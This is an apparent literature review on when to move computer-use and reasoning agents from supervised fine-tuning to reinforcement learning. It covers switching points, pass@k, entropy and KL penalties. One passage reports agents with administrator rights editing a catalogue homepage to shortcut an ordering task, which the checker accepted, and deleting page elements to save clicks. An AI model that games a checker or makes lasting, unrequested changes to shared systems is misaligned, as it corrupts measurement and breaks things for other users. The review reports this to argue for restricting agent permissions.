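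A bootstrap can use repeated samples of the finished runs to compare hyperparameter values, such as batch sizes of 64 and 512. For each sample, the program draws runs at random with replacement and records the batch size of the best one. After 1,000 samples, the share of wins for 512 estimates how likely it is to belong to the best configuration. Values that the random search tried more often would win more often by chance, so the program draws their runs with a lower probability.

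This makes good use of runs that differ in many ways at once. But it provides no information about combinations that nobody tried, as Vattikonda and colleagues acknowledge. A method that uses the best run in each sample also gives weight to lucky runs.

The analysis covered three starting points: the untrained student, and the student after 2.5 and 7.6 exaFLOPs of SFT. Several settings changed from helpful to harmful, or the reverse, depending on the starting point.

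| Setting | With little or no SFT | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum that favours partly mastered tasks | Helps | Hurts |
| Showing the agent error messages | Helps | Little or no benefit |
| Subtracting the group's average reward | Raw rewards work better | Helps |
| Probability ratio and trust region | Hurt | Can help |
| Discount rate | Above 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that the curriculum, which picks tasks near a target success rate, hurts a warm-started student by making it concentrate too much on hard tasks. The trust region, which GRPO enforces by clipping, limits how far one batch can move the policy. Cautious updates slow down an untrained student because it still has much to learn, but after SFT a bad update can undo more of what the student has already learned.

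The discount rate determines how much credit an early action gets for a later reward. If the reward arrives after the fifth action, a rate of 0.9 gives the first action 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the full credit. A rate of 0.5 gives it 6%, so the low rate mostly trains the last steps before success. Vattikonda and colleagues think the low rate suits a warm-started agent because it puts more weight on tasks the agent already handles well. They also found that entropy falls sharply early in SFT and slowly afterward, and speculate that this explains why the best settings shift.

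A sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the agent favour its most likely tokens quite strongly, worked best at all three starting points. Dropping attempts with zero advantage from the batch helped in most cases.

The shifts also complicate the main result. For the curves that compare switching points, Vattikonda and colleagues used the same settings for every run, with no curriculum and a discount rate of 0.9. The untrained student would have done better with a curriculum, and the most heavily trained student with a lower discount rate. The settings therefore put both ends of the comparison at a disadvantage, which may exaggerate the benefit of switching in between. This problem affects the scores in the first table less, since the researchers selected those runs from the random search.

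### Tasks that no switching point solved

On WorkArena, performance levelled off at around 40% after nine or ten epochs, and 14 of the 33 tasks, many of which involve sorting or filtering lists, stayed unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues blame sparse rewards and the teacher's limitations. Changing when training switches from imitation to reinforcement learning does not fix either problem.

Long training also produced shortcuts. The agents had administrator rights in the business software, and one task was to order hardware through a catalogue. Instead of going through the catalogue, an agent edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The checker accepted the order, but the edited homepage remained for every agent that used the system afterwards, and some of them failed because the page no longer looked as expected. Other agents created or deleted page elements to save clicks.

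Lasting changes that agents make to the software can affect measurement as well as safety. GRPO compares attempts on the assumption that they face the same task, which is no longer true if one attempt alters a page that the next one uses. Vattikonda and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can change permanently. Resetting the software after every attempt would also prevent one attempt's changes from affecting the next.

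### Single clicks on a synthetic desktop

The best test with images concerns grounding, which means clicking the element that an instruction describes. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on this task. Their 54,425 examples come from a browser-based copy of Windows 11, where software can read the exact position of every button from the page's code.

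They prepared the model for RL in three ways. The first, direct SFT, teaches it to output the centre of the target.

The other two use what Li Chen and colleagues call Self-Family Distillation. A teacher model sees the screenshot, the instruction and a hint giving the target's approximate position, which the software has shifted at random by up to 3% of the screen's width or height. The teacher proposes a click, and the software discards the click if it misses the target. The student model, which gets no hint, learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible token.

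In the version without an outside model, the teacher is a running average of the student's parameters. After each update, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the student. In the other version, the teacher is a fixed 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger teacher was more reliable, with at least one accurate click in 81% of its small batches, compared with 62% for the averaged student.

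Distillation penalizes near misses less than direct SFT does. If the teacher spreads its probability over several neighbouring positions, the student learns to do the same, so its clicks may be more varied when RL begins.

Li Chen and colleagues ran the supervised stage for 1,000 steps of 32 examples each. They started GRPO from step 100, after about 3,200 examples, and from step 900, after about 28,800, when the model's accuracy on the training data had levelled off. Each RL run took another 1,000 steps with the same settings. The reward is 0.1 for readable output plus up to 1 for closeness to the target's centre, so two clicks inside the same button can earn different rewards. The screenshots are fixed, but for a single click this differs little from online RL.

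The table shows the percentage of clicks that landed inside the target. "Windows copy" means held-out examples from the synthetic desktop. "Real screens" is the average of three grounding benchmarks (ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-V2) with real screenshots, which are out of distribution for this model.

| Supervised stage | Test | No RL | RL from step 100 | RL from step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
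| Direct SFT | Windows copy | 82.1 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| Direct SFT | Real screens | 60.8 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Distillation, averaged student | Windows copy | 76.8 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Distillation, averaged student | Real screens | 64.5 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| Distillation, 4B teacher | Windows copy | 76.5 | 76.5 | 79.7 |
| Distillation, 4B teacher | Real screens | 65.0 | 66.3 | 64.4 |

The original model scored 70.0% on the Windows copy and 60.9% on real screens. Direct SFT therefore added 12 points on the kind of screen it trained on and nothing on the others. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses professional software, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 45.8% by step 500 and recovered only to 47.1% by step 1,000.

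In all three cases, switching early was better by 1.2 to 2.0 points on real screens, and switching late was better by 3.2 to 3.6 points on the Windows copy. The right choice for this model therefore depends on where it will be used. A developer building an agent for one fixed application might reasonably prefer to switch late.

The advantage on real screens is also uneven. On ScreenSpot-V2, early and late starts scored within 0.1 points of each other in two of the three cases. With the 4B teacher, nearly all of the difference came from ScreenSpot-Pro (55.7% against 53.0%) and OSWorld-G (54.5% against 51.4%, a difference of 16 clicks out of 510).

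Training noise is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. Li Chen and colleagues repeated the early run with the 4B teacher three times, and its results varied by at most 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.4 on OSWorld-G. However, all three repeats started from the same SFT checkpoint, and the researchers didn't report repeats of the late runs. All the scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same real-screen benchmarks.

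How the model learned from demonstrations mattered about as much as when it switched to RL. Distillation from the 4B teacher without RL scored 65.0% on real screens, higher than direct SFT followed by RL at either switching point.

### Entropy collapse as a possible cause

Li Chen and colleagues propose that late starts do worse on real screens because of entropy collapse. Long SFT concentrates the model's predictions so heavily on one position that all eight clicks in a group can land on the same spot, which makes the group uninformative. In their training logs, the late start with the 4B teacher had lower entropy and more such groups than the early start, and the difference lasted throughout RL.

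They present this as a hypothesis and say their experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations, such as how far SFT had already moved the model from its original state. One of their results fits entropy collapse poorly. In the late run with the 4B teacher, accuracy on OSWorld-G rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in the first 100 steps of RL, then fell to 47.5% by step 1,000. If entropy collapse had left the policy with almost no learning signal, it shouldn't have changed that much. RL may instead have continued what SFT had begun, improving the model on the synthetic desktop while making it worse on other screens.

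Researchers could help settle whether low entropy is the main cause of the gap on real screens by raising the late start's sampling temperature until its clicks are as varied as the early start's. If the gap remained, low entropy could not be the main cause.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies favour an early switch. Vattikonda and colleagues included RL with no SFT, and their results show that the switch can come too early. Li Chen and colleagues tested switching only at steps 100 and 900, so some point in between might have been better than either. They didn't run RL from the original model, so their results can't show whether the first 100 steps of SFT helped.

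Neither study tests a large vision-language agent on long tasks. Vattikonda and colleagues' student model has 8 billion parameters, takes no images as input and needs at most about ten steps. Li Chen and colleagues' model processes images but has only 2 billion parameters and makes a single click.

An experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer to testing when to switch. In their simulated app, they started RL on the 7-billion-parameter model after one, two, three, four and five epochs of SFT. The model with one epoch began RL with the lowest reward but learned fastest and ended with the highest. They conclude that this checkpoint still produced varied answers and could adapt more easily.

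But this comparison used single-turn RL on recorded steps, and it measured only reward during training, not whether the agents reached their targets in the live app. The reward combines four scores, for action type, click position, icon name and format. The type and format scores were nearly perfect early in training, so the difference probably lies in clicking the right icon. Whether the early start would also do better with multi-turn RL is untested.

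"Early" also refers to very different amounts of training in these experiments. Yan and colleagues' SFT set has 60,864 examples, so their earliest checkpoint had probably been trained on twice as many examples as the late checkpoint in *WinDOM*. A rule such as "switch after 100 steps" or "switch after one epoch" won't transfer between projects.

### Switching too early and too late in text-only models

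Experiments on text-only reasoning cover a wider range of switching points, and several show problems with switching both too early and too late. The clearest case is *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), which started RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 both collapsed. After one epoch, the model still made basic errors, which RL then amplified. After 16, it scored higher before RL than the 8-epoch checkpoint, but its token probabilities differed about five times as much between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. GRPO relies on these probabilities being the same.

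*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports only a lower limit on how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should precede RL. RL worked poorly from a checkpoint at 1,000 SFT steps and much better from one at 2,000. Later checkpoints, up to 4,000 steps, were just as trainable with RL.

At the other end, *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared RL after 2 and after 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics, using a 4-billion-parameter model. By epoch 32, the training loss had fallen to 0.002, meaning that the model typically gave each demonstrated token a probability of 99.8%. Before RL, the 32-epoch model was slightly more accurate than the 2-epoch model (15.8% against 15.2%), but its entropy was about an eighth as high, and it gained much less from RL. Its RL gradients were larger but moved its parameters less, so a lack of signal alone does not explain the smaller gain.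 This is another reason to doubt that identical attempts fully explain the results in *WinDOM*.

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) likewise reports cases in which extra epochs raised the score after SFT and lowered it after RL.

### Dividing a fixed set of problems

A developer with a fixed set of training problems must also decide how many to use for SFT and how many to save for RL. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPEAR*, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 7,500 mathematics problems. They increased the share used for SFT from zero in steps of 10% and ran RL on the rest. Accuracy was highest with 30% for SFT, or about 2,250 problems, and declined gradually beyond that.

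Every problem added to SFT was taken away from RL, so the decline could come from too much imitation, too little RL or both. The result therefore doesn't clearly support an early switch. Li and colleagues suggest that more SFT leaves the model with less variety to explore, but the experiment can't confirm this.

Their RL stage is also unusual because it still uses the teacher's demonstrations. The software extracts the formulas and variable assignments from the teacher's and student's solutions, then finds the longest sequence of steps they share in the same order. If each solution has three steps and two match in order, the score is 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67. The reward adds half of this score to the 1 point for a correct answer, for a total of 1.33, and a badly formatted response gets 0. Because the teacher's solutions guide the student during RL, the student may need less SFT beforehand than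 if the reward depended only on the answer.

### Evidence for a later switch

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion using a much larger set of demonstrations. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on up to 889,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. During SFT they tracked the loss on solutions held out from training (the validation loss), which falls, then levels off, and rises again once the model starts to overfit. Final performance was highest when RL began after this loss had levelled off or risen slightly. This held on mathematics and on tests from other fields.

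RL without SFT was ahead at first. Within 25 exaFLOPs it reached an average of about 71.5 points on mathematics, against 69.8 for SFT. But RL soon levelled off, while SFT continued to improve and peaked at 76.9, and RL after that raised the score further. (Ding and colleagues judge switching points by an estimated ceiling, which they get by fitting a curve to each RL run and extending it to unlimited compute. The ranking on a real budget could differ.)

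Differences in the demonstrations probably explain part of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues had a huge, varied set from a much stronger teacher, so their student still had a lot to learn late in SFT. Liu and colleagues' student went through the same examples 32 times. *WinDOM*'s examples all show one synthetic desktop, so with further SFT the model mainly learned more about that desktop. On this reading, training should switch to RL when the model can learn little more from the demonstrations that will be useful elsewhere, which happens sooner with a small or narrow set than with a large, varied one. Some repetition seems harmless. In most experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL.

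The compute budget matters too. Ding and colleagues' results favour RL when compute is scarce and longer SFT when it is plentiful. Vattikonda and colleagues' comparison ends at a modest budget. The two studies use different models and tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

For a vision-language agent on long tasks, switching too early is probably riskier than switching too late, because errors compound. *CUA-Master*, the computer-use recipe described earlier, switches to reinforcement learning only when further rounds of SFT bring little improvement. But a success rate of 8.4% at the start of reinforcement learning was enough for *EmbodyAgent*.

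The direct way to find the right point is to start RL from several checkpoints and compare the results, but this takes a lot of compute. In Yan and colleagues' simulated app, SFT took 3 to 4 GPU-hours and each single-turn RL run took about 48. Trying five starting points would take about 240 GPU-hours, and an agent that needs a real phone emulator or a virtual machine for every attempt would need far more compute.

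## How can a good starting checkpoint be recognised in advance?

Two SFT checkpoints with the same success rate can improve by very different amounts in RL. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, which a success rate averaged over tasks does not measure. The checkpoint with the highest success rate is therefore not always the best one to start from.

### Two checkpoints with the same score

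Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have a single-attempt success rate (pass@1) of 50%. Pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, is 50% for A but $1 - 0.5^8 \approx 99.6\%$ for B.

When checkpoint A attempts a task eight times, the attempts either all succeed or all fail, so they give GRPO no learning signal. Checkpoint B's groups of eight contain both successes and failures 99.2% of the time, which makes them useful for training. Real checkpoints fall between these extremes, but long SFT can make a model more like A by making it repeat its mistakes as reliably as its successes.

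### Estimating pass@k

The usual estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The agent attempts each task $n$ times, where $n$ is at least $k$, and succeeds $c$ times. The estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn from the $n$ recorded ones without replacement, are all failures. Any $k$ of the recorded attempts are a fair sample of $k$ independent attempts, so the estimate is correct on average.

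With 2 successes in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 76.7%. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into $1-(1-p)^8$ gives 65.6%, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average. Applying the formula to the success rate over all tasks is worse, because it gives 99.6% for both A and B.

The same attempts also yield an estimate of how often a group of $G$ rollouts would be informative:

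$$1 - \left[\binom{n-c}{G} + \binom{c}{G}\right]\Big/\binom{n}{G}$$

With 2 successes in 16 and groups of eight, the informative share is again 76.7%. With 14 successes, pass@8 is 100%, but the informative share is still 76.7% because some groups would contain only successes.

### Predicting results in mathematics

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues examined how well scores after SFT predict scores after RL. They used more than a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of text-only models with up to 12 billion parameters, and tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL (R² = 0.43).

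Repeated examples were one reason for the weak link between scores after SFT and scores after RL. In one comparison on MATH-500, models trained on varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower after SFT than models trained repeatedly on fewer examples, but 5.94% higher after RL. With Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising for four epochs, while the score after RL stopped improving after two.

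The SFT score was also misleading for short examples. Training on the shortest solutions raised it faster than training on a random selection, but led to a clearly lower score after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to imitate but the model learns less from them about hard problems.

Two other measurements, held-out loss and pass@64, worked better. Held-out loss, the validation loss that Ding and colleagues tracked, can rise even while the success rate is still improving, and models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL. The researchers estimated pass@64 from 256 answers per question.

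To compare the predictors, they fitted a straight line to some of the SFT models and used it to predict the RL results of the others. The figures are R² values averaged over 100 random splits.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
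| Selection of examples | Llama 8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Both predictors also ranked the models better than the score after SFT did. Their rank correlations with the final results were at least 0.90, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the score after SFT.

Held-out loss has no entries in the last two rows because it can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples. A model trained on short solutions will have a high loss on long ones whether or not it has overfitted. Pass@64 avoids this problem, but its R² of 0.57 for Mistral varied widely between splits. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. Qwen3 4B isn't in the table because different kinds of SFT made little difference to its final score, so there was little variation to predict.

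Training loss cannot replace held-out loss as a guide to a good starting checkpoint. Liu and colleagues' mathematics model gained little from RL after its training loss fell to 0.002, but *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* reports no harm from a training loss of about 0.0004.

### When pass@64 barely changes

Models with similar pass@64 scores can differ greatly in how reliably they solve problems. A model with a 5% success rate has a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, but only 34% of its groups of eight attempts are informative.

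*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) reports such a case in a text model that writes code. Aphale and Liu started GRPO from five SFT checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with three random seeds each. Before RL, pass@64 ranged from 89.7% to 93.2% across the checkpoints, while the other figures varied much more.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
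|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 gave the worst result in both of the last two columns, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The first and last checkpoints differ by 32.5 points in the peaks, which come from 20 attempts per problem during training. They differ by only 4.4 points in the last column, which comes from a more thorough evaluation with 128 attempts per problem.

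Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to low entropy, which makes attempts nearly identical and groups uninformative. With groups of eight, most groups are uninformative once the success rate falls below 8.3%. One run from the last checkpoint started at 18.7%, where about 81% of groups are informative by the same formula, and fell to 2%, where 85% are uninformative. Uninformative groups can explain why the model didn't recover, but not why it started getting worse. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started RL with success rates of 35% to 41% and did not decline in this way.

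Their proposed warning threshold, an entropy of 0.18, also has a problem. It flags the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which did best in the thorough evaluation.

Higher entropy isn't always better. When Aphale and Liu trained the 5.8-epoch checkpoint with label smoothing, which shifts some of the target probability evenly onto all other tokens, its pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but its peak pass@10 during RL was only 21.4%, the lowest of any run. The extra variety was spread over arbitrary tokens instead of plausible alternatives. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), the best starting points for GRPO had moderate entropy, while an earlier checkpoint with high entropy and later ones with almost none did worse.

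*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) tested the role of entropy in agents that work in a command-line terminal. After RL, agents whose warm start had also trained them to predict the terminal's output had higher entropy and a better pass@16 than agents trained only on actions. Raising the action-only agents' sampling temperature until the entropies matched did not narrow the gap in pass@16. The kind of variation in the agents' attempts evidently mattered more than the overall amount.

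### Predictions for agents

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* comes closest to a direct test on agents, though its model is text-only and uses a tool to run code. The researchers chose their starting checkpoint by pass@k and rollout length. After one epoch of SFT, the model called the tool often but got stuck in loops and repeated checks, so many attempts hit the length limit. With more SFT, it solved more problems, but eventually it began copying its teacher's habits, including the length of the teacher's answers. The researchers tried RL from three checkpoints, and it worked only from the middle one. This supports choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and rollout length, but the test was small.

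*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called sampling lift, which is pass@16 minus pass@1. With eight attempts instead of 16, the lift would be zero for checkpoint A and 49.6 points for checkpoint B. In a small text model for agent tasks, checkpoints whose lift had levelled off improved little in later training. The researchers combined the lift with scores on 20 benchmarks to forecast how well later checkpoints would call software functions. However, their checkpoints came from pre-training, and the later training consisted of SFT and distillation, so the study didn't test how SFT checkpoints respond to RL.

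A checkpoint can also become a better starting point for RL without scoring higher. *ComputerRL* (2025) trained computer-use agents with RL until progress stalled, then ran SFT on successful attempts saved from different points in training. The score hardly changed, but entropy rose, and a second round of RL brought large gains. The higher entropy may not have caused those gains, since the saved attempts also gave the agent a more varied set of solutions.

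A further approach predicts which behaviours will spread during RL. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-weight of a behaviour changes in each batch by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that contain the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant fitted to one completed run. A few dozen groups from the starting checkpoint are enough to measure $\pi$ and $\bar{A}$. In the earlier example of an agent that does badly with its tools, half of the rollouts called a tool and their average advantage was −0.5, so the product is −0.25 and tool calls should become rarer. For a useful habit that appears in 2% of rollouts with an average advantage of +2, the product is only +0.04, so the habit would grow slowly at first. This forecast was more accurate than one based on frequency alone. Applying it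 to visual agents is an inference, but it would require only labelling which rollouts zoom in, go back or call a tool.

### Measurements for a visual agent

No single number is reliable enough to choose a checkpoint, but several cheap measurements can rule out bad ones.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid actions | Attempts that fail because of their format | Practical experience; an inference as a predictor of RL gains |
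| Share of informative groups | Whether GRPO has a signal at the start | Follows from the formula; recorded for single clicks at two starting points |
| Entropy at action tokens | Whether the agent still tries different actions | Mixed results for overall entropy in text models; an inference for clicks |
| Pass@k by task type | Which tasks RL could improve | Tested on mathematics and one text agent with a code tool |
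| Short trial of RL | Whether training improves the policy | Used with text models and robots; early results can mislead |

The first thing to measure is the share of the model's actions that are valid, because the other measurements mean little if that share is low. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes the purpose of SFT as getting a model's attempts "well-formed enough to grade". The share has to be very high on long tasks because format errors, like other errors, compound over many steps.

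Developers should measure informative groups on the RL training tasks, using the temperature, group size and reward planned for RL. Tests at temperature zero would hide the variation that GRPO uses. Even then, the measurement may not identify one checkpoint as best for every purpose. *WinDOM*'s late checkpoint had fewer informative groups but was still the better start for the synthetic desktop.

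Measuring entropy takes more care with a visual agent than with a text model. Aphale and Liu measured it only where the answer begins, which in many agents is the first word of the reasoning. For clicks, the relevant tokens are the action type and the coordinates. Even there, raw entropy can be misleading. An agent that spreads its clicks evenly over ten points on the same button has an entropy of 2.30, although every click has the same effect. An agent that splits its clicks equally between one point on each of two buttons has an entropy of only 0.69, although its attempts may well earn different rewards. It would make sense to group clicks by the element they hit before calculating entropy.

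Pass@k should be broken down by task type, because an average can hide a group of tasks that the agent never solves. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for text agents that use tools. RL left pass@64 unchanged in one category of tasks, raised it modestly in another, and raised it substantially in a third, where SFT had lowered it below the original model's level.

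Running time limits how large $k$ can be. A hundred tasks with 16 attempts each would take 52 hours in total if each attempt lasted 117 seconds, the median for *EmbodyAgent*'s successes. With 256 attempts per task, as in the mathematics experiments, they would take 832 hours. Sixteen attempts are enough for a rough estimate of pass@8, but not to establish that a checkpoint can't solve a task.

Scores on recorded steps are easier to obtain than success rates on whole tasks, but Yang and colleagues argue that they only weakly predict those rates, because recordings leave out other valid actions and the screens an agent reaches when it acts on its own. Held-out SFT loss has the same two weaknesses, so it may not predict results for phone or desktop agents as well as it does in mathematics.

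### A short trial of reinforcement learning

A trial run shows how a checkpoint responds to the actual reward and settings. The first check is whether the policy moves at all. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of text models, the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint grew from 0.013 to 0.084 in a successful run but reached only 0.003 in an unsuccessful one. In four other runs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was too low to move the policy noticeably from any checkpoint. A trial with no improvement can therefore result from the wrong settings rather than a bad checkpoint.

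Aphale and Liu propose stopping a run at step 150 if entropy has fallen by more than half since step 10, which would save 62.5% of the compute in a 400-step run. However, they chose this threshold using the same runs they tested it on, and the rule would not have stopped the run from the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the second-lowest peak.

In robotics, *Z-1* (2026) used early RL progress in simulation to help decide, for each task, whether RL should also update the part of the model that processes images and language. This doesn't show how well such trial runs predict the final score.

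The checkpoint with the highest success rate after a short trial may not be the best one to start from. In Yan and colleagues' simulated app, the checkpoint that finished with the highest reward had started with the lowest. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in robot policies. RL from an SFT checkpoint started well ahead of RL without one but then improved slowly, especially on tests that required different movements. How fast the score rises on held-out tasks is a more useful guide than the score itself.

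Even the trend can mislead, since a trial that ended during *EmbodyAgent*'s temporary breakdown would have missed most of its later gains. A trial's result can also depend on chance. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), RL from some early checkpoints of a text model worked with some random seeds and failed with others. If the budget allows only a few trials, it is probably better to repeat them on the two most promising checkpoints than to try every checkpoint once.

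## How is the training itself changed at the handover?

RL can start from the SFT checkpoint and never use the demonstrations again. The agent may then lose skills that earn no reward yet but will matter later in training. To prevent this, developers can add a KL penalty, keep an imitation loss running during RL, or return to SFT from time to time. All of these can also preserve bad habits, so their strength and duration matter.

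### The KL penalty and its optimum

For a single decision, RL with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the starting checkpoint. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

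Each action's weight is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the checkpoint almost always fills in the calendar form field by field, and types the event into a quick-entry box with probability 0.001. The box gets 0.5 more reward on average. With the coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1, the box gains a factor of $e^5$, or 148, relative to the form. Its weight is then 0.148 against 0.999 for the form, so its probability rises to 13%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the factor to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the box's probability to 96%. The two choices are equally likely at $\beta$ = 0.072.

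These figures describe the agent as it would be after unlimited training. A low coefficient doesn't make the agent any more likely to try the box for the first time, and at the start it tries the box in only about 1 in 1,000 attempts.

GRPO changes the effective strength of the penalty because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. When two of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.433, so a coefficient of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.043 with raw rewards. At a success rate of 1%, it is equivalent to about 0.01. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on tasks that the agent rarely solves.

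The number of steps matters too. If an app responds predictably and the penalty adds up over steps, the same formula applies to whole trajectories. Suppose only one route earns the reward of 1, and the checkpoint has a 10% chance of making the right choice at each of its ten steps. The route has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and at $\beta$ = 0.05 the formula gives it a final probability of about 5%. If only one of the ten choices were unlikely, the final probability would be near 100%. Many implementations average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, which makes it much weaker on long tasks.

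Some developers set the coefficient so low that it barely affects the optimum. *ComputerRL*, the study of desktop agents, uses 0.0003. By the single-step formula, an action with a reference probability of 0.001 then needs a reward advantage of only 0.002 to become the more likely choice.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so developers have to choose which policy comes first. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the version above, averages over the current policy's choices, so it is large when the policy often does something the checkpoint rarely did. $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \parallel \pi)$ averages over the checkpoint's choices, so it is large when the policy has stopped doing something the checkpoint did.

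In the earlier choice between AM and PM, the checkpoint gave PM a probability of 0.9 and AM 0.1. If RL lowers AM's probability to 0.001, the policy-weighted divergence is 0.10 and the reference-weighted divergence is 0.37. As AM's probability approaches zero, the policy-weighted divergence levels off at 0.105 while the reference-weighted one grows without limit, so only the reference-weighted penalty strongly discourages losing an option completely.

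It also has a different optimum:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the quick-entry box, the two penalties give these final probabilities:

| Coefficient $\beta$ | Policy-weighted penalty | Reference-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 90% |

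With the reference-weighted penalty, the box's share is close to $1 - \beta/0.5$ at the two lower coefficients, almost regardless of how rare the box was at first, and the form has the remaining share. This penalty makes it easier to adopt a rare action and harder to abandon a common one.

Minimising the reference-weighted penalty amounts to SFT with the old checkpoint as the demonstrator, in the situations the current policy reaches. Most researchers call the policy-weighted penalty "reverse" KL, but some papers call it "forward", so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name.

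### Forgetting in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) is a well-known early demonstration of what the penalty prevents. It trained a model to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft gameplay videos, then used RL to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The model sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse but takes no instructions, so it is a forerunner of vision-language agents. Making the pickaxe requires collecting wood, crafting tools, mining iron, smelting it in a furnace and finding diamonds. The model earned a reward for each item along the way.

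RL from random parameters earned almost no reward. The best version started from a model with extra imitation training on the early game and used a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in more than 80%. Without the penalty, the same model stopped improving after 100,000 of roughly 1.3 million episodes and obtained only early items such as logs, planks and crafting tables.

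The researchers attribute this to forgetting. While an agent is still learning to chop wood reliably, it gets no reward for smelting iron because it never has any iron to smelt. Updates that improve its chopping can erase what it learned about furnaces from the videos. The penalty preserves that knowledge until the agent can use it. Each version had only one training run, but the gap between them was large.

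A phone agent could lose skills in the same way. If it can't yet open the right app, it won't reach the form inside, so RL won't reinforce its ability to fill in that form.

### Fixed, fading and absent penalties

A fixed penalty keeps pulling the policy back even when forgetting is no longer a danger. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) describes training the same Minecraft model further with a penalty coefficient that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% per iteration, so it halves about every 693 iterations. For the quick-entry box, a single halving from 0.1 moves the policy-weighted optimum from 13% to 96%. The researchers let the penalty fade so that the agent could reach an optimal policy. They found the penalty important early in training, even though they updated only small modules added to the model. In robotics, a fading penalty did better than a constant one in *Leveraging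 Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*.

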